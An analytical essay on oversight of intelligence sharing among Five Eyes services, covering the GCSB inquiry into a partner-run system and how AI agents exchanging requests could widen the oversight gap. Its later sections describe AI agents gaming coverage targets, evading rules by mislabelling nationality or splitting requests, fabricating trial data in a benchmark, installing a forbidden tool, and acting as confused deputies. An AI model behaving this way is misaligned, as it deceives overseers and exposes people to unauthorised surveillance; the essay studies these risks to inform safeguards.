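The GCSB did not break the law by agreeing to host the system, mainly because the law on sharing was loose. The agency could give intelligence to anyone the minister had authorised. In 2008 the minister had authorised it to provide "reports on foreign intelligence" to a long list of agencies, including this partner. Horsley concluded that the phrase had to include data likely to contain or produce intelligence, although most people would not call a stream of signals data a report. The authorisation set no limits on what the agency could share or how.

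Ministers signed these authorisations with very little information. For the 2008 authorisation, the GCSB supplied no application or advice on risks, and it did not mention automated arrangements. The authorisations that replaced it were also broad, although the GCSB gave slightly more information to support them. A minister could therefore authorise the system's data sharing without knowing that the system existed.

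The impropriety was that the GCSB kept the decision from the minister. The law at the time made the GCSB's work "subject to the control of the Minister", and Horsley reasoned that ministers cannot control what they have not been told about. Under government guidance, officials were also supposed to inform ministers promptly of significant matters. A briefing would have forced the GCSB to explain its legal concerns and how the agreement dealt with them, and the minister could then have taken the question to Cabinet.

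The sharing was found to be lawful, but Horsley concluded that the GCSB had not fully complied with the minister's authorisation, which from 2017 required it to follow a policy on human rights risks. The partner was an "approved party" under that policy, so the GCSB could share with it freely unless specific and reliable information pointed to a human rights breach. But the GCSB neither received nor asked for the purposes of the taskings, so it had no obvious way of getting such information.

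The GCSB also needed legal authority to collect the signals, which it had, although none of its applications for that authority mentioned the system. From September 2017 it owed a duty of candour to the people who decided on its applications, and Horsley found that it had met this duty. In his view, those decisions depended on facts about the collection, and the system was relevant to the earlier decision to share.

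Justice Mosley took a broader view in Canada, holding that a judge had to know about the allies' role before granting a warrant. The New Zealand case differs in that the GCSB staff who wrote the applications had never heard of the system. Still, the narrower view awkwardly allows an agency to count as fully candid about a warrant without mentioning that a partner's equipment will select some of the signals and send them abroad.

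It would have been unlawful for the GCSB to collect new signals at the partner's request to support a military operation, because its authorisations did not cover that purpose. Some requests did ask the GCSB to change what it collected. In its replies, the GCSB confirmed only that it had changed the feeds, so the records do not show whether it also changed its collection. Horsley hoped it had never collected signals for this purpose but had "no comfort that it did not".

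### The partner's side of the exchange

The inquiry could not establish whether any tasking in New Zealand supported military action. The GCSB's collection locations made this less likely than for other hosts, but did not rule it out. The NZ Herald described the technology as likely used to kill people. That may be fair for the programme as a whole, given its military use elsewhere, but no one has shown that data from New Zealand was used this way.

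If anyone recorded whether the partner used the system for military action, the record is in the partner's files. The Inspector-General has no authority over a foreign agency and could not examine its systems or discuss their operation with its staff. He also decided not to ask the partner about military use. RNZ's *'No realistic possibility' foreign agency will reveal if spy system used for* (2024), a report by New Zealand's public broadcaster, gives his reasons. The tasking records were too thin, the system's actions were hard to trace, and states closely guard their records of military action based on intelligence.

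He was probably right about how the partner would have answered. But asking would have taken little effort, and a refusal would at least have put on record that the partner would not account for its use of New Zealand's data.

The visibility gap in this case was also wider than the model of five services and ten links suggests. Horsley was free to search the GCSB's files, but much of what he was looking for had never entered them, so neither better access to GCSB records nor an exemption from the third-party rule would have helped him.

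None of this proves circumvention. The agreement ruled out targeting New Zealanders, and the inquiry found no evidence that they were targeted. The case more closely illustrates the dangers of sending data to a partner and dividing an operation between states. The GCSB was responsible for the collection and the partner for the analysis, but nobody in New Zealand could confirm that the tasking complied with New Zealand law.

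### The register, the audit and the review of partner requests

Horsley made five recommendations. The GCSB should write guidance on consulting the minister about significant international agreements, and review and monitor those agreements on a set timetable. It should compile a register of all collection and analysis systems that foreign partners operate in New Zealand, and audit its systems, including any that belong to partners. It should also make sure the Inspector-General's office can see agreements when the GCSB enters into them.

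The register of partner-run systems is probably the most useful of these. Since July 2021, both New Zealand services have had to keep a central register of their arrangements with foreign agencies, but it does not show which systems are running. In this case, managers had forgotten the agreement while the equipment kept working. With a list of partner-run systems, an inspector can visit each one and ask who tasks it.

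The GCSB accepted all five recommendations. GCSB (2024) acknowledged failings in the decision and in the management of the system, but said the report examined what could be called a historical issue. That view is reasonable, because the agency had one senior lawyer when it agreed to host the system and now has a substantial legal team, and under the 2021 policy the minister must approve any arrangement that involves new policy. The Inspector-General also thought a repeat was less likely.

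The GCSB had finished the audit by September 2024, according to RNZ's *GCSB completes audit of systems, including capabilities of foreign partners* (2024), and the Inspector-General was satisfied with progress on the other recommendations. The public has learned less about the other partner system, whose problems led to the discovery. The GCSB refused to say what that system did. RNZ's *GCSB foreign spying capability under scrutiny* (2024) reports that its director-general, Andrew Clark, said only that all systems requiring authorisation had it. His statement is not very reassuring, because the GCSB could have said the same of the system it had lost track of.

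The recommendations do not directly address consent by silence. A partner-run system could be on the register, have the minister's approval and still accept every request that nobody objects to. RNZ (2026) reported that Clark said in March 2026 that the GCSB had good control over whether to withhold intelligence from partners, including when a partner wanted to pass it to a country outside the Five Eyes. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how the agency handles individual requests.

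In *Work Programme 2025-26*, Inspector-General Horsley (2025) proposed to review how the GCSB approves partners' requests for information from "a specific access". The programme does not name the source of the data. He planned to sample requests, including some about later use or redistribution, and look for risks that his earlier work on raw data and human rights assessments had missed. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security's *IGIS Annual Report for 2024-25* summarises the raw data review, and the office will publish nothing further on it. The annual report raised no major concerns about either service's conduct, but found that neither kept its operational policies sufficiently up to date.

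A year later the review of partner requests had barely begun. Horsley (2026), in *Work Programme 2026-27*, expected to do most of it in the coming year. He had become more cautious about the method and would first explore whether sampling requests would work. He would then check how the GCSB assesses requests and what conditions and assurances it obtains. He also wanted to find a way to monitor requests over the longer term.

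The Inspector-General's office is small for this task. It started the year with the Inspector-General, his deputy, a senior legal adviser and two senior investigators to oversee two intelligence services. They also had to organise the Five Eyes overseers' conference and monitor the services' use of artificial intelligence, the subject of a separate review.

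## How much of the exchange is automated and what AI does in it now

Allied services have passed data between their computers automatically for decades, but their overseers have only recently begun to ask what AI does inside the agencies. Three activities are easy to confuse. First, a service can use AI on material it already holds. Second, two services can let their systems exchange data without anyone approving each transfer, which requires no AI. Third, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without approval of each step, could send requests to a partner's systems and answer requests from them.

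Lena, the protester from state A, might be affected by all three. If A's service runs her messages through translation software, it is using AI on its own material. If B's computers search a cable every night for the phone numbers on A's list and send A the matches, the transfer is automatic, though a simple matching program can do this. If an AI agent at A's service detects that Lena often calls a man in B, requests his messages from an agent at B's service, and receives them before any officer in either country has read the request, software has done both the tasking and the transfer.

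### Keyword lists and automatic forwarding

The keyword lists of the Five Eyes' ECHELON network are an early example of automated sharing. In 1996 the journalist Nicky Hager reported that stations in New Zealand forwarded intercepted messages to the NSA if they contained a word from the American list, without anyone in New Zealand having to read them first.

A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2001 that the five countries ran a joint interception system, though probably a less capable one than the press had suggested. Because the inquiry had no power to inspect the agencies' files, it is better evidence that the network existed than that the keyword lists worked exactly as Hager described.

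Official bodies have since confirmed similar arrangements at Bad Aibling, in Canada's sharing of internet metadata and in the system that New Zealand's GCSB hosted. None of these findings depended on AI. The Canadian and New Zealand cases show that an agency can lose control of an automated exchange that runs on fairly ordinary software.

### Raw data and standing requests

The European human rights institutions that intervened in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* argued that technology had blurred the line between solicited and unsolicited material. They told the court that intelligence services had once mostly exchanged finished intelligence but now increasingly exchanged raw data. They gave examples from several European states and argued that automation blurred the line even where the services had an agreement governing their cooperation.

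The distinction is easy to apply to a single report, because an inspector can compare the request with the reply, but much harder to apply to a continuous feed. Suppose A's service agreed in 2020 to receive everything B collects from a certain cable, and Lena's messages arrive in 2026. A's service asked for the feed, but never for her messages. If the whole feed counts as solicited, the 2020 request covers millions of messages from people nobody had in mind. If her messages count as unsolicited, they fall outside the Strasbourg court's test, and A's service may not have needed anyone's approval to receive them.

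The institutions were outsiders making an argument, and the court did not rule on how often such exchanges occur. The AIVD's standing exchanges of unevaluated data support their description for at least one European service.

### AI inside individual services

The clearest recent account of how a Five Eyes member uses AI comes from New Zealand. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, June 2026) reported that neither of the country's intelligence services had enabled AI decision-making or relied on AI outputs for decisions. They used AI to speed up slow work, such as sorting large, disorderly data for people to analyse. Horsley's impression was that staff in both services understood that a person has to verify the results.

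Sorting still influences what people decide. If a program ranks 10,000 intercepted messages and an analyst reads the top 200, a person makes every judgement about those 200, but the ranking determines which 9,800 go unread. Leaving those messages unread may protect their writers' privacy, but an error in the ranking could expose an innocent person or hide a threat without any official having made a decision that an inspector could review.

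New Zealand's intelligence law does not mention AI. An agency needs a warrant to do something otherwise unlawful, such as secretly watching a private place, and the warrant authorises the intrusion rather than the software that assists it. Horsley found that the agencies had approached AI cautiously but their documents could describe the risks better. Guidance on the tools was spread across their filing systems, and he warned that vital information might be scattered as the number of tools grows. The GCSB has reason to heed this warning because it has already lost track of a partner's system on its own premises.

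An expert group inside the agencies is responsible for creating a central record of the AI systems in use. Horsley's public summary does not cover partner services, so readers cannot tell whether the record will include tools from allies, or whether the agencies already use AI to sort allies' raw data.

Australia's Inspector-General reported in *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) that six intelligence agencies were not using AI for autonomous action or decisions, though a small number wanted to explore systems with more autonomy. The inquiry took about three months and relied largely on the agencies' written answers, so the findings are weaker evidence than an inspection of the systems would have been. They also describe the tools of early 2024. By October 2025 the office had told the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council about an inquiry into the agencies' use of AI, but the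 council's public summary does not give the results.

During inspections, IPCO, Britain's oversight body, asks whether AI will increase the number of people public authorities can investigate, and how it will change the intrusion on those people and on others caught up in an investigation (IPCO, 2025). The commissioner's technical advisers have also written a framework for judging whether an AI model's intrusion is proportionate, but it does not replace the legal test (IPCO, 2025, spring update).

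Canada's review agency, NSIRA, told ministers in October 2025 that it would study how government departments define, use and govern AI in national security work. According to the notification letter for its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NSIRA may inspect some technical systems independently, and it has a legal right to all the departments' information except cabinet confidences. It could therefore check what the departments say about their software, which would make its findings more reliable than Jessup's. The letter does not mention foreign partners. NSIRA listed the review as in progress in December 2025.

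The AI uses that Canadian agencies have made public are fairly modest. The security service, CSIS, planned to test AI for transcribing audio and translating documents in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). In 2024, a government advisory group asked the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their AI systems. CSIS and CSE replied that they could disclose only so much, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME.

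Campaigners think the agencies are doing much more than they disclose. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concluded that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. Their tools can probably map relationships, predict people's movements and pick out targets. The group focused on Britain and drew on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. Its wording is suitably cautious, because these sources show what agencies buy and want better than they show what analysts do every day.

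Privacy International also concluded that the British agencies use AI with few guardrails, because the government exempts them from many of the rules that apply elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of the AI rules, but the agencies still need warrants for intrusive surveillance, and the commissioner can inspect how they use the results. It is still unclear whether inspectors can tell what an AI system has done with the material, though there is some evidence from the Netherlands.

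### Bulk data in the Netherlands

The Dutch overseer, CTIVD, examined how the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, handle bulk datasets. These sometimes hold millions of entries, mostly about people the services are not investigating and never will. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) warns that AI could make these datasets more useful and more intrusive. In the cases CTIVD studied, staff had searched for specific details, such as the owner of a phone number, and CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms.

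CTIVD found that some departments were using bulk datasets outside the legal safeguards. The services called this "support" for their work, such as improving models or applications. They did not apply the legal time limits to these datasets, remove unnecessary data or set the required access rules. Only a limited number of employees could access the data, which CTIVD considered a reasonable protection in practice. It still ruled that exempting the datasets from the safeguards was unlawful, because the law does not provide for such an exemption.

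The ministers responsible for the two services accepted that their policy had no legal basis. In a letter to the Dutch senate, AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), they said the datasets contained mainly technical information and very little personal data. They promised to address the problem in a new intelligence law and offered to discuss with CTIVD what to do until then.

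In *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order*, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom inferred from the report that the services appear to be training their own AI on citizens' data. That is possible, but the word "models" can also mean ordinary statistical software, and CTIVD's example does not specify AI.

CTIVD also found that the services' logs were inadequate. The logs show who looked up which data, but not reliably whether that person was authorised at the time, because employees change departments and access rules change. They also make it hard to tell whether the person then used the data. CTIVD recommended automated tracking that would show which facts in an intelligence report came from which dataset. The ministers agreed to investigate this, but said they would have to weigh the benefits against the storage needed.

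The ministers also rejected CTIVD's recommendation to create a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together. CTIVD wanted one because an investigation can combine the results of searches in each dataset. The ministers replied that the current rules require the services to assess each dataset separately, and that assessing them together would probably put fairly harmless ones under strict controls. Their concern is practical, but the recommendation matters for AI because software that can search many datasets at once makes it easier to build a detailed picture of someone from collections that each reveal little.

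CTIVD left the sharing of bulk data with foreign services out of this investigation, but its report shows that Dutch law treats data received from them differently. If the AIVD obtains a bulk dataset by hacking, it must destroy the data after eighteen months unless a minister grants an extension, and CTIVD's decision on the extension is binding. If a foreign service supplies the dataset, the head of the AIVD only has to review whether to keep it after one, two or three years, depending on its sensitivity, and CTIVD has no binding say in the decision.

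In this respect, Dutch limits are looser for a partner's data than for data the service hacked itself. The looser rules also cover purchased data and data from informants, so lawmakers did not create them only for allies' data. CTIVD found that datasets in this broad group are more often sensitive than those the services acquire with special powers such as hacking. It recommended that the new law base safeguards on how intrusive the use of a dataset is, whatever its source, which would remove the difference. The difference matters more as AI improves, because a service that keeps a dataset for years can later search it with tools that did not exist when the data arrived.

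### Models and platforms that cross between agencies

Official documents contain much less about AI that allies share with each other. The most direct statement is in the AI strategy of Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). CSE aims to develop the governance and quality checks to deploy "AI models and supporting systems developed by Five Eyes and other key partners", and to pursue joint AI priorities with the Five Eyes. The strategy shows that CSE expects to use its allies' models, but not whether any are in use or what they would do.

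A shared model fits poorly into the usual categories of exchange. If the NSA gave CSE a model for translating Farsi, CSE could run it entirely on its own computers and send nothing back. CSE would be using AI within one service, even though the NSA had chosen the training data and tested the model. The transfer might also carry information, because someone could extract or infer sensitive training data from the model, a risk listed in CSE's strategy. An overseer who counts only the reports and datasets sent between countries could therefore miss information contained in a model.

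The United States has ordered more ambitious exchanges among its own agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the heads of the intelligence community, the NSA and the defence and energy departments 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, meant to work across several separate secure networks. The deadline fell in early October 2026.

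The exchanges are for the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as American departments and agencies. A separate provision covers sharing American findings about threatening foreign AI with allies. The memorandum is therefore not evidence of a common AI platform for the Five Eyes, though it also called for an annex whose contents are classified.

The American exchanges could still affect allies' material. If GCHQ sent the NSA intercepted messages for a counter-terrorism investigation, and the NSA wanted to use them to train a model shared with other American agencies, it would probably have to ask GCHQ first under the third-party rule. The memorandum requires agencies to follow the law and protect Americans' privacy, but it does not mention conditions foreign partners attach to their data.

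### AI agents that deal with a partner's systems

None of these official documents describes an AI agent in one service sending requests to another service or answering them. The New Zealand review is the best evidence against such agents. Horsley found that neither agency had enabled AI to make decisions, which rules out an agent there deciding which of a partner's requests to grant. Jessup's findings suggest the same for Australia, but only as of 2024.

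There is less evidence on the three larger members. CSE promises in its strategy that people will have ultimate control over the outcomes of its AI systems. It also requires an expert to remain responsible for AI outputs that support decisions "wherever appropriate", which leaves CSE to judge when that is. Britain's commissioner has published questions and a method for assessing models, but neither covers requests between services. The American memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff without delay. Agencies could use these models as agents, but the memorandum does not specify whether those agents may contact an ally's systems.

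Outsiders can infer little about what the larger agencies are doing from the lack of public evidence, because services rarely reveal how they exchange data. A service could also start using an AI agent without any new agreement between governments. If two services' computers already exchange queries, one service could have an agent write its queries, and the other might notice only that it was receiving more of them.

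## Whether AI systems exchanging data and tasking would widen the gap

No public document describes two allied services whose AI agents send each other requests, so nobody can yet measure how this would affect oversight, though it is possible to work out what the effect would depend on. Suppose A's service and B's service each run an agent. A's agent turns analysts' questions into requests, B's agent decides which to grant, and requests from B to A work the same way. Officers set the goals and the rules but do not approve each request.

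The closest study of this problem is about businesses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by Australia's industry department, examines AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can log, test and stop all of them. Once its agents deal with a supplier's agents, each company keeps its own logs and monitoring, which stay separate unless the two companies connect them. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity". It closely resembles the visibility gap between national overseers, and the report covers both the failures it could cause and possible remedies.

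The evidence for this analysis is still limited. Few of the companies consulted in 2026 had deliberately connected several agents, even within one business, so much of the analysis relies on experiments, security demonstrations and comparisons with older automated systems.

### Silence and standing queries

The GCSB's agreement with its partner let tasking go ahead unless the GCSB objected, and the inquiry counted at least 45 taskings over about seven years. If B's AI agent sent 10,000 requests a day under a similar agreement, and A's service had an hour to object to each, about 400 requests would arrive during that hour. Officers could read only a few of them, but A's service could still truthfully tell its overseer that it had a veto over every request.

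Adding a few more officers would not help much. Reid and colleagues write that people who supervise fast automated processes come to trust the output too readily, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge them. Their report recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the system down when requests exceed it. A small service that depends on its partner may be reluctant to delay the partner's requests just because its own staff are busy.

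The two services could easily program the exchange to reject any request that nobody has approved, instead of treating silence as consent. The exchange would be slower, though, and speed is probably why they wanted agents.

Standing queries cause a legal problem that is harder to fix. British law and the Strasbourg court both apply their main tests when a service asks a partner for something. Suppose that in January an officer in A approves a query for people who plan to break into the arms fair. A's agent turns this into search terms and revises them as results come in. In April it adds the phone number of Lena, the protester from A, because she has called two people on the list. B's agent returns her messages within a minute.

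It is unclear when, or even whether, A's service requested Lena's messages. The officer had not heard of her in January, and nobody made a decision in April. The British ban on asking a partner to intercept someone in the British Islands without a warrant depends on where the person making the request believes the target is. If an AI agent wrote the request, there may be no person who had any belief about where Lena was.

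A legislature could settle this by treating every new search term as a new request. The agent would then have to stop and check for a warrant each time. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any action that needs special permission. In their example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A query that began under a valid warrant could likewise continue after a judge cancelled the warrant.

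### Scores, models and chains of requests

B's agent might send a score, such as a 0.87 probability that Lena belongs to a group planning a break-in, rather than her messages. It might calculate that score from messages B intercepted, travel records from C and phone data that A itself supplied. A's service would have trouble applying the third-party rule to the score, because three services contributed to it and nothing in it identifies them. The British handling rules would probably not apply, since they cover content that can be identified as intercepted. An officer who read Lena's messages might notice that she was a citizen of A, but would see no sign of it in a list of 500 scores linked to phone numbers.

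A trained model is even harder to link to the people whose data went into it. If B trains a model on intercepted messages and gives it to A, the model contains no file on Lena that anyone could delete. A judge's order to destroy her irrelevant messages would not clearly apply to any part of the model.

Reid and colleagues discuss a partial solution called taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of data with its origin and keeps the tag through every later stage. This could work well for scores. Lena's score of 0.87 would arrive with tags for A, B and C, and A's service would know whom to ask before passing it on. Tags are less useful for a model trained on material from five services, because everything the model produced would carry all five tags. Each service would have to seek the other four's consent for every use, or the services would have to agree to ignore the tags.

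Conditions can also disappear while an agent is working. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier steps with a shorter summary, which may leave out a restriction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this by giving an agent the same task with the restriction preserved or lost. The agent had to inspect a failed software update and plan how to reverse it, but its instructions forbade it to carry out the plan. The runs began with identical steps and diverged only after the restriction was lost. An agent could lose a restriction such as "Do not pass this to a third country" in the same way.

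The risk grows when requests pass through several states. Suppose A's agent is not allowed to read Lena's messages but B's agent is. A's agent requests them, and B's agent treats the request as approved by someone in A. Computer security specialists call B's agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its permissions on behalf of one that lacks them. The term also describes circumvention fairly exactly. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are particularly prone to becoming confused deputies, because developers generally do not train these models to question the authority behind an instruction.

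B's agent might then query C's, which might query D's. If A's service cancelled the original query because its warrant had expired, the agents in C and D could keep searching unless the cancellation also reached them. Each country's overseer would see a request from a trusted ally and a lawful answer.

Reid and colleagues propose narrowing an agent's authority at every handover, so that C's agent could do no more for B than A had allowed B to do. Among allies, this would require B to tell C what A's law permits, and C to build that into its software. Even a shared form might not be enough, because two organisations can give the same field different meanings. In an example from the report, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March and the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Similarly, "authorised" could mean a judge's warrant in A and a manager's approval in B.

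### Fewer staff and a reward for coverage

People who handle requests sometimes notice that something is wrong. Employees helped to uncover the problems at Bad Aibling and in Denmark. If AI agents handled the requests, fewer employees would see anything to report. Inspectors would also have fewer emails in which staff discussed their work.

This loss is real but easy to exaggerate. Having GCSB staff present did little to control the partner's system. A program that rejected every request without a stated purpose would have been a better safeguard than an officer who thought it was not their place to ask. But the program could not detect that a stated purpose was absurd or raise the matter with a judge. Privacy International wants British law to prohibit some uses of AI by intelligence agencies, especially in automated decision-making.

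The way a service rewards its AI agent could widen the gap. Suppose A's service scores its agent by the share of analysts' questions it answers within a week. For questions about some people, the agent can either prepare a warrant application or ask B. Suppose also that of every 100 warrant applications, judges refuse 20 and another 30 take longer than a week, so 50 produce an answer in time, compared with 90 of every 100 requests to B. The score treats a judge's refusal the same as a technical failure, so if the service trains or adjusts the agent to improve its score, the agent will come to favour B.

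Nobody in A would have decided to avoid the judges, but the result would still be circumvention.

The same pressure could act on both sides. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. Similarly, A's agent might find that B readily answers questions about A's citizens, while B's agent finds that A readily answers questions about B's. The two services would then be swapping surveillance of each other's citizens, as critics have long alleged, but without any agreement to do so. The comparison is loose, because petrol stations can see each other's prices and earn money from raising them, but it does show that automated systems can produce a forbidden result that their owners never ordered.

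### A bad instruction or a misaligned system

Suppose A's overseer discovers that the agent has sent B 300 requests about A's own citizens. The agent may simply have followed bad instructions, which set a goal of maximising coverage and included no rule about citizens. If so, the service can fix this by adding the rule and no longer counting a judge's refusal as a failure.

The agent may instead be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In this case the instructions already contain the rule, and the agent can explain it correctly when an officer asks. It still finds ways around the rule, perhaps by recording Lena's nationality as unknown or by splitting a request about her into several that look harmless. Rewriting the rule may only change how the agent evades it. AI researchers often count bad specification as one cause of misalignment, but an overseer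 needs to separate the two because their remedies differ.

In experiments, AI agents sometimes break rules they have been given. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 40 simulated work tasks in which breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule would improve a performance figure. In one task, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. One model claimed without evidence that the other 25 patients' results were data entry errors, and replaced them with invented values that met the eligibility limit. An AI agent working for an intelligence service would be doing much the same thing if it changed the nationality field in Lena's file.

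Each task came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only described the target as desirable. The second is closer to a reward for coverage, and it gives better evidence of misalignment because nobody had demanded the result. In that version, the 12 models broke the rules in between 0% and 56.4% of runs, and nine of them did so in at least a quarter.

Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in the tasks and warn against using the results to estimate how often agents would misbehave in real deployments, which would include an intelligence service. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs across both versions, so giving an agent a target does not inevitably lead to violations. But the study found no reliable improvement from one generation of models to the next, so a service could not assume that a newer model would be safer.

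An overseer who reads only the request log cannot tell the two causes apart, because the same 300 entries appear in both cases. The overseer also needs the agent's instructions and the measure its developers used to reward it. Technical staff could then run a copy of the agent with the rule stated plainly and see whether the requests stopped. This test would not always be conclusive, because the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

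### What software could record and enforce

Automation could also give overseers much better records. Horsley had to reconstruct the GCSB's taskings from old emails and incomplete monthly reports. An automated exchange could record every request when an agent sends it, including its purpose, its legal basis and the date its authority expires. The software could reject any request missing one of these details.

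Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of structured form for agents generally. In one example, a travel-booking agent that receives a vague message fills the gaps with assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When it receives a form with blank fields, it stops and asks for the missing details. A form does not guarantee a truthful answer, and an agent could enter "counter-terrorism" 10,000 times a day. But an inspector could at least count those entries and ask about them, which is impossible if no purpose is recorded.

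Software could also enforce the conditions attached to shared data. If A's service sent Lena's messages to B with a three-month limit, B's system could automatically delete them or block searches of them after three months. The Dutch services are already building something similar for their own staff. In their reply to CTIVD's report on bulk data, the ministers responsible for the AIVD and MIVD said that a new application would automatically let staff search data only during the period a permission covers. They also warned that the wider technical improvements would take long and sustained effort. Coordinating such changes between two countries would presumably take longer.

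There is good reason to prefer rules in software to rules in an agent's instructions. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After someone forwarded it ordinary material that made the general instruction seem more relevant, it installed the tool without waiting for permission. The study concludes that developers should write prohibitions as rules that the machine enforces. This is a single case, but the reasoning applies to any agent that must balance competing instructions. A database that blocks the release of messages from A's citizens protects Lena whether or not the agent follows the rule.

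The database first has to identify Lena as a citizen of A. A simple filter like the one at Bad Aibling could miss her if she used a foreign email service. AI could combine more clues, such as the language of her messages, the times of her calls and the places her phone had been, but it would have to examine more of her life to determine whether to leave her alone.

A could give B a list of its citizens' phone numbers and email addresses, but sharing that list would itself be a serious intrusion. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let one party prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. With a suitable system, B might learn only that a particular number belonged to someone A protects. A well-designed version could also keep A from learning which number B had asked about. The check would still miss a citizen who had a new number that A did not know.

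A waiting period could partly solve the problem of consent by silence. Reid and colleagues suggest a delay before transactions between organisations become final, because a company often cannot reverse them on its own. Intelligence is even harder to take back once a partner has read it. The services could hold ordinary requests for a day and release urgent ones immediately, with a compulsory review the next morning. But a delay only helps if someone uses it to check the requests, and 10,000 would still be waiting each day.

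### Ten improper requests in 10,000

In an invented example, A's service sends B 10,000 requests a day, ten of which are improper because they concern A's citizens and lack the necessary warrant. A's overseer has three reviewers, who each check 20 requests a day at about 24 minutes each, so together they check 60. Checking every request at that pace would take 500 reviewers.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them improper, and reviewers check 60 at random. If they recognise every improper request they see, they can expect to find 0.06 a day, or one about every 17 days, in which time the agent sends 170. In roughly one month out of six, they find none. The review does not protect people whose messages are in the unchecked requests.

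Sampling is better at measuring the problem. In a year the reviewers check 21,900 requests and can expect to find about 22 improper ones, from which they could estimate that the agent sends between 6 and 15 improper requests a day. That is precise enough to show a minister that the problem is real and to detect a large change after the service alters its rules.

AI could make the same three reviewers much more effective. Suppose a program reads all 10,000 daily requests and flags nine of the ten improper ones, along with 1% of the proper ones. It would flag about 109 requests a day. If the reviewers checked 50 of these, they would find around four improper requests a day instead of one every 17 days. With their remaining time, they could check ten requests chosen at random to learn what the program was missing.

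The reviewing program would also need testing. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator may make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates, particularly if both use the same kind of model. If A's agent mistook Lena for a foreigner because she wrote in a foreign language, a reviewing program built on the same model might repeat the error. The overseer should use a different model where possible.

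The report also recommends testing human reviewers by planting known errors in their work. If the three reviewers caught only 15 of 20 planted improper requests, the true number of improper requests would probably be about a third higher than the estimate from their sample.

These calculations cover only the requests in A's log. Suppose B's agent also runs 5,000 searches a day on data that A supplied, and only B records them. If 50 of those searches are improper, the real total is 60 a day, but A's reviewers will still estimate about ten. Checking ten times as many requests or buying a better program would not help them find the other 50.

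### Who holds the partner's log

Comparing the two services' logs would reveal some of what is missing. If A logged 10,000 requests and B logged receiving 10,400, someone has to explain the other 400. The services could even compare coded fingerprints of the entries without showing each other their full records. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals any tampering, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. They acknowledge that a signature does not prove an action happened. It only commits the organisation to its account, making a false entry easier to hold against it later.

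Whether AI would widen or narrow the gap therefore depends mainly on who holds the log at the partner's end and who may read it. The table compares four arrangements for the case where A's service has sent Lena's messages to B.

| Who holds B's log | Who may read it | What A's overseer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| B's service only | B's service and B's overseer | What A sent and on what conditions, but not what B did next |
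| B's service, with automatic comparison against A's log | Both services see the mismatches | That entries are missing, but not necessarily why |
| B's service, with a full copy in A | A's service, and A's overseer if the third-party rule allows | B's recorded searches and transfers of Lena's messages |
| A body that both states set up | Both overseers | The same, and the body could also investigate gaps |

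The present situation is closest to the top row. A's overseer depends on B even for old records, and in the GCSB's case the partner could not supply all of them.

Keeping a full copy of the log in A looks like the most practical improvement. An overseer with broad access at home could then read that part of the foreign record without inspecting anything abroad. Several European countries already give their expert overseers such access. B's service would have reason to object, because the log would show A which people B was interested in. The services could limit the copy to searches of data that A had supplied, which would protect B's other work and still cover the searches A's overseer most needs to see.

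Even a full copy of the log would cover only the system that produced it. If B's service moved Lena's messages into another database, later searches of that database would not appear in the shared log. If B's system recorded the export, A's overseer would see it and could ask B's overseer to trace the messages further.

Reid and colleagues are fairly optimistic that organisations can repair a broken chain of records. They mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks cooperated without exposing their secrets, improving fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But the banks all wanted to catch the same criminals. Two intelligence services may both benefit from an exchange that harms only Lena, and neither would have much reason to build a log that exposed it.

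The petrol stations are a closer comparison. Reid and colleagues note that when algorithms collude, the companies usually gain and their customers pay, so a company has little reason to adopt controls by choice. They conclude that common rules must require the controls. Intelligence services can write common rules, but no court will normally enforce them. Their report also leaves out the cases that critics of intelligence sharing worry about most, in which the people in charge of an agent break the rules they have agreed to.

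The argument that AI systems would widen the gap is stronger if no new rules are made. Two services could introduce a standing query or a coverage target by changing their software, without a new law. Overseers can improve their review of the home service's log with money and technical staff, but to read the partner's log they need the agreement of a foreign government and probably new legislation.

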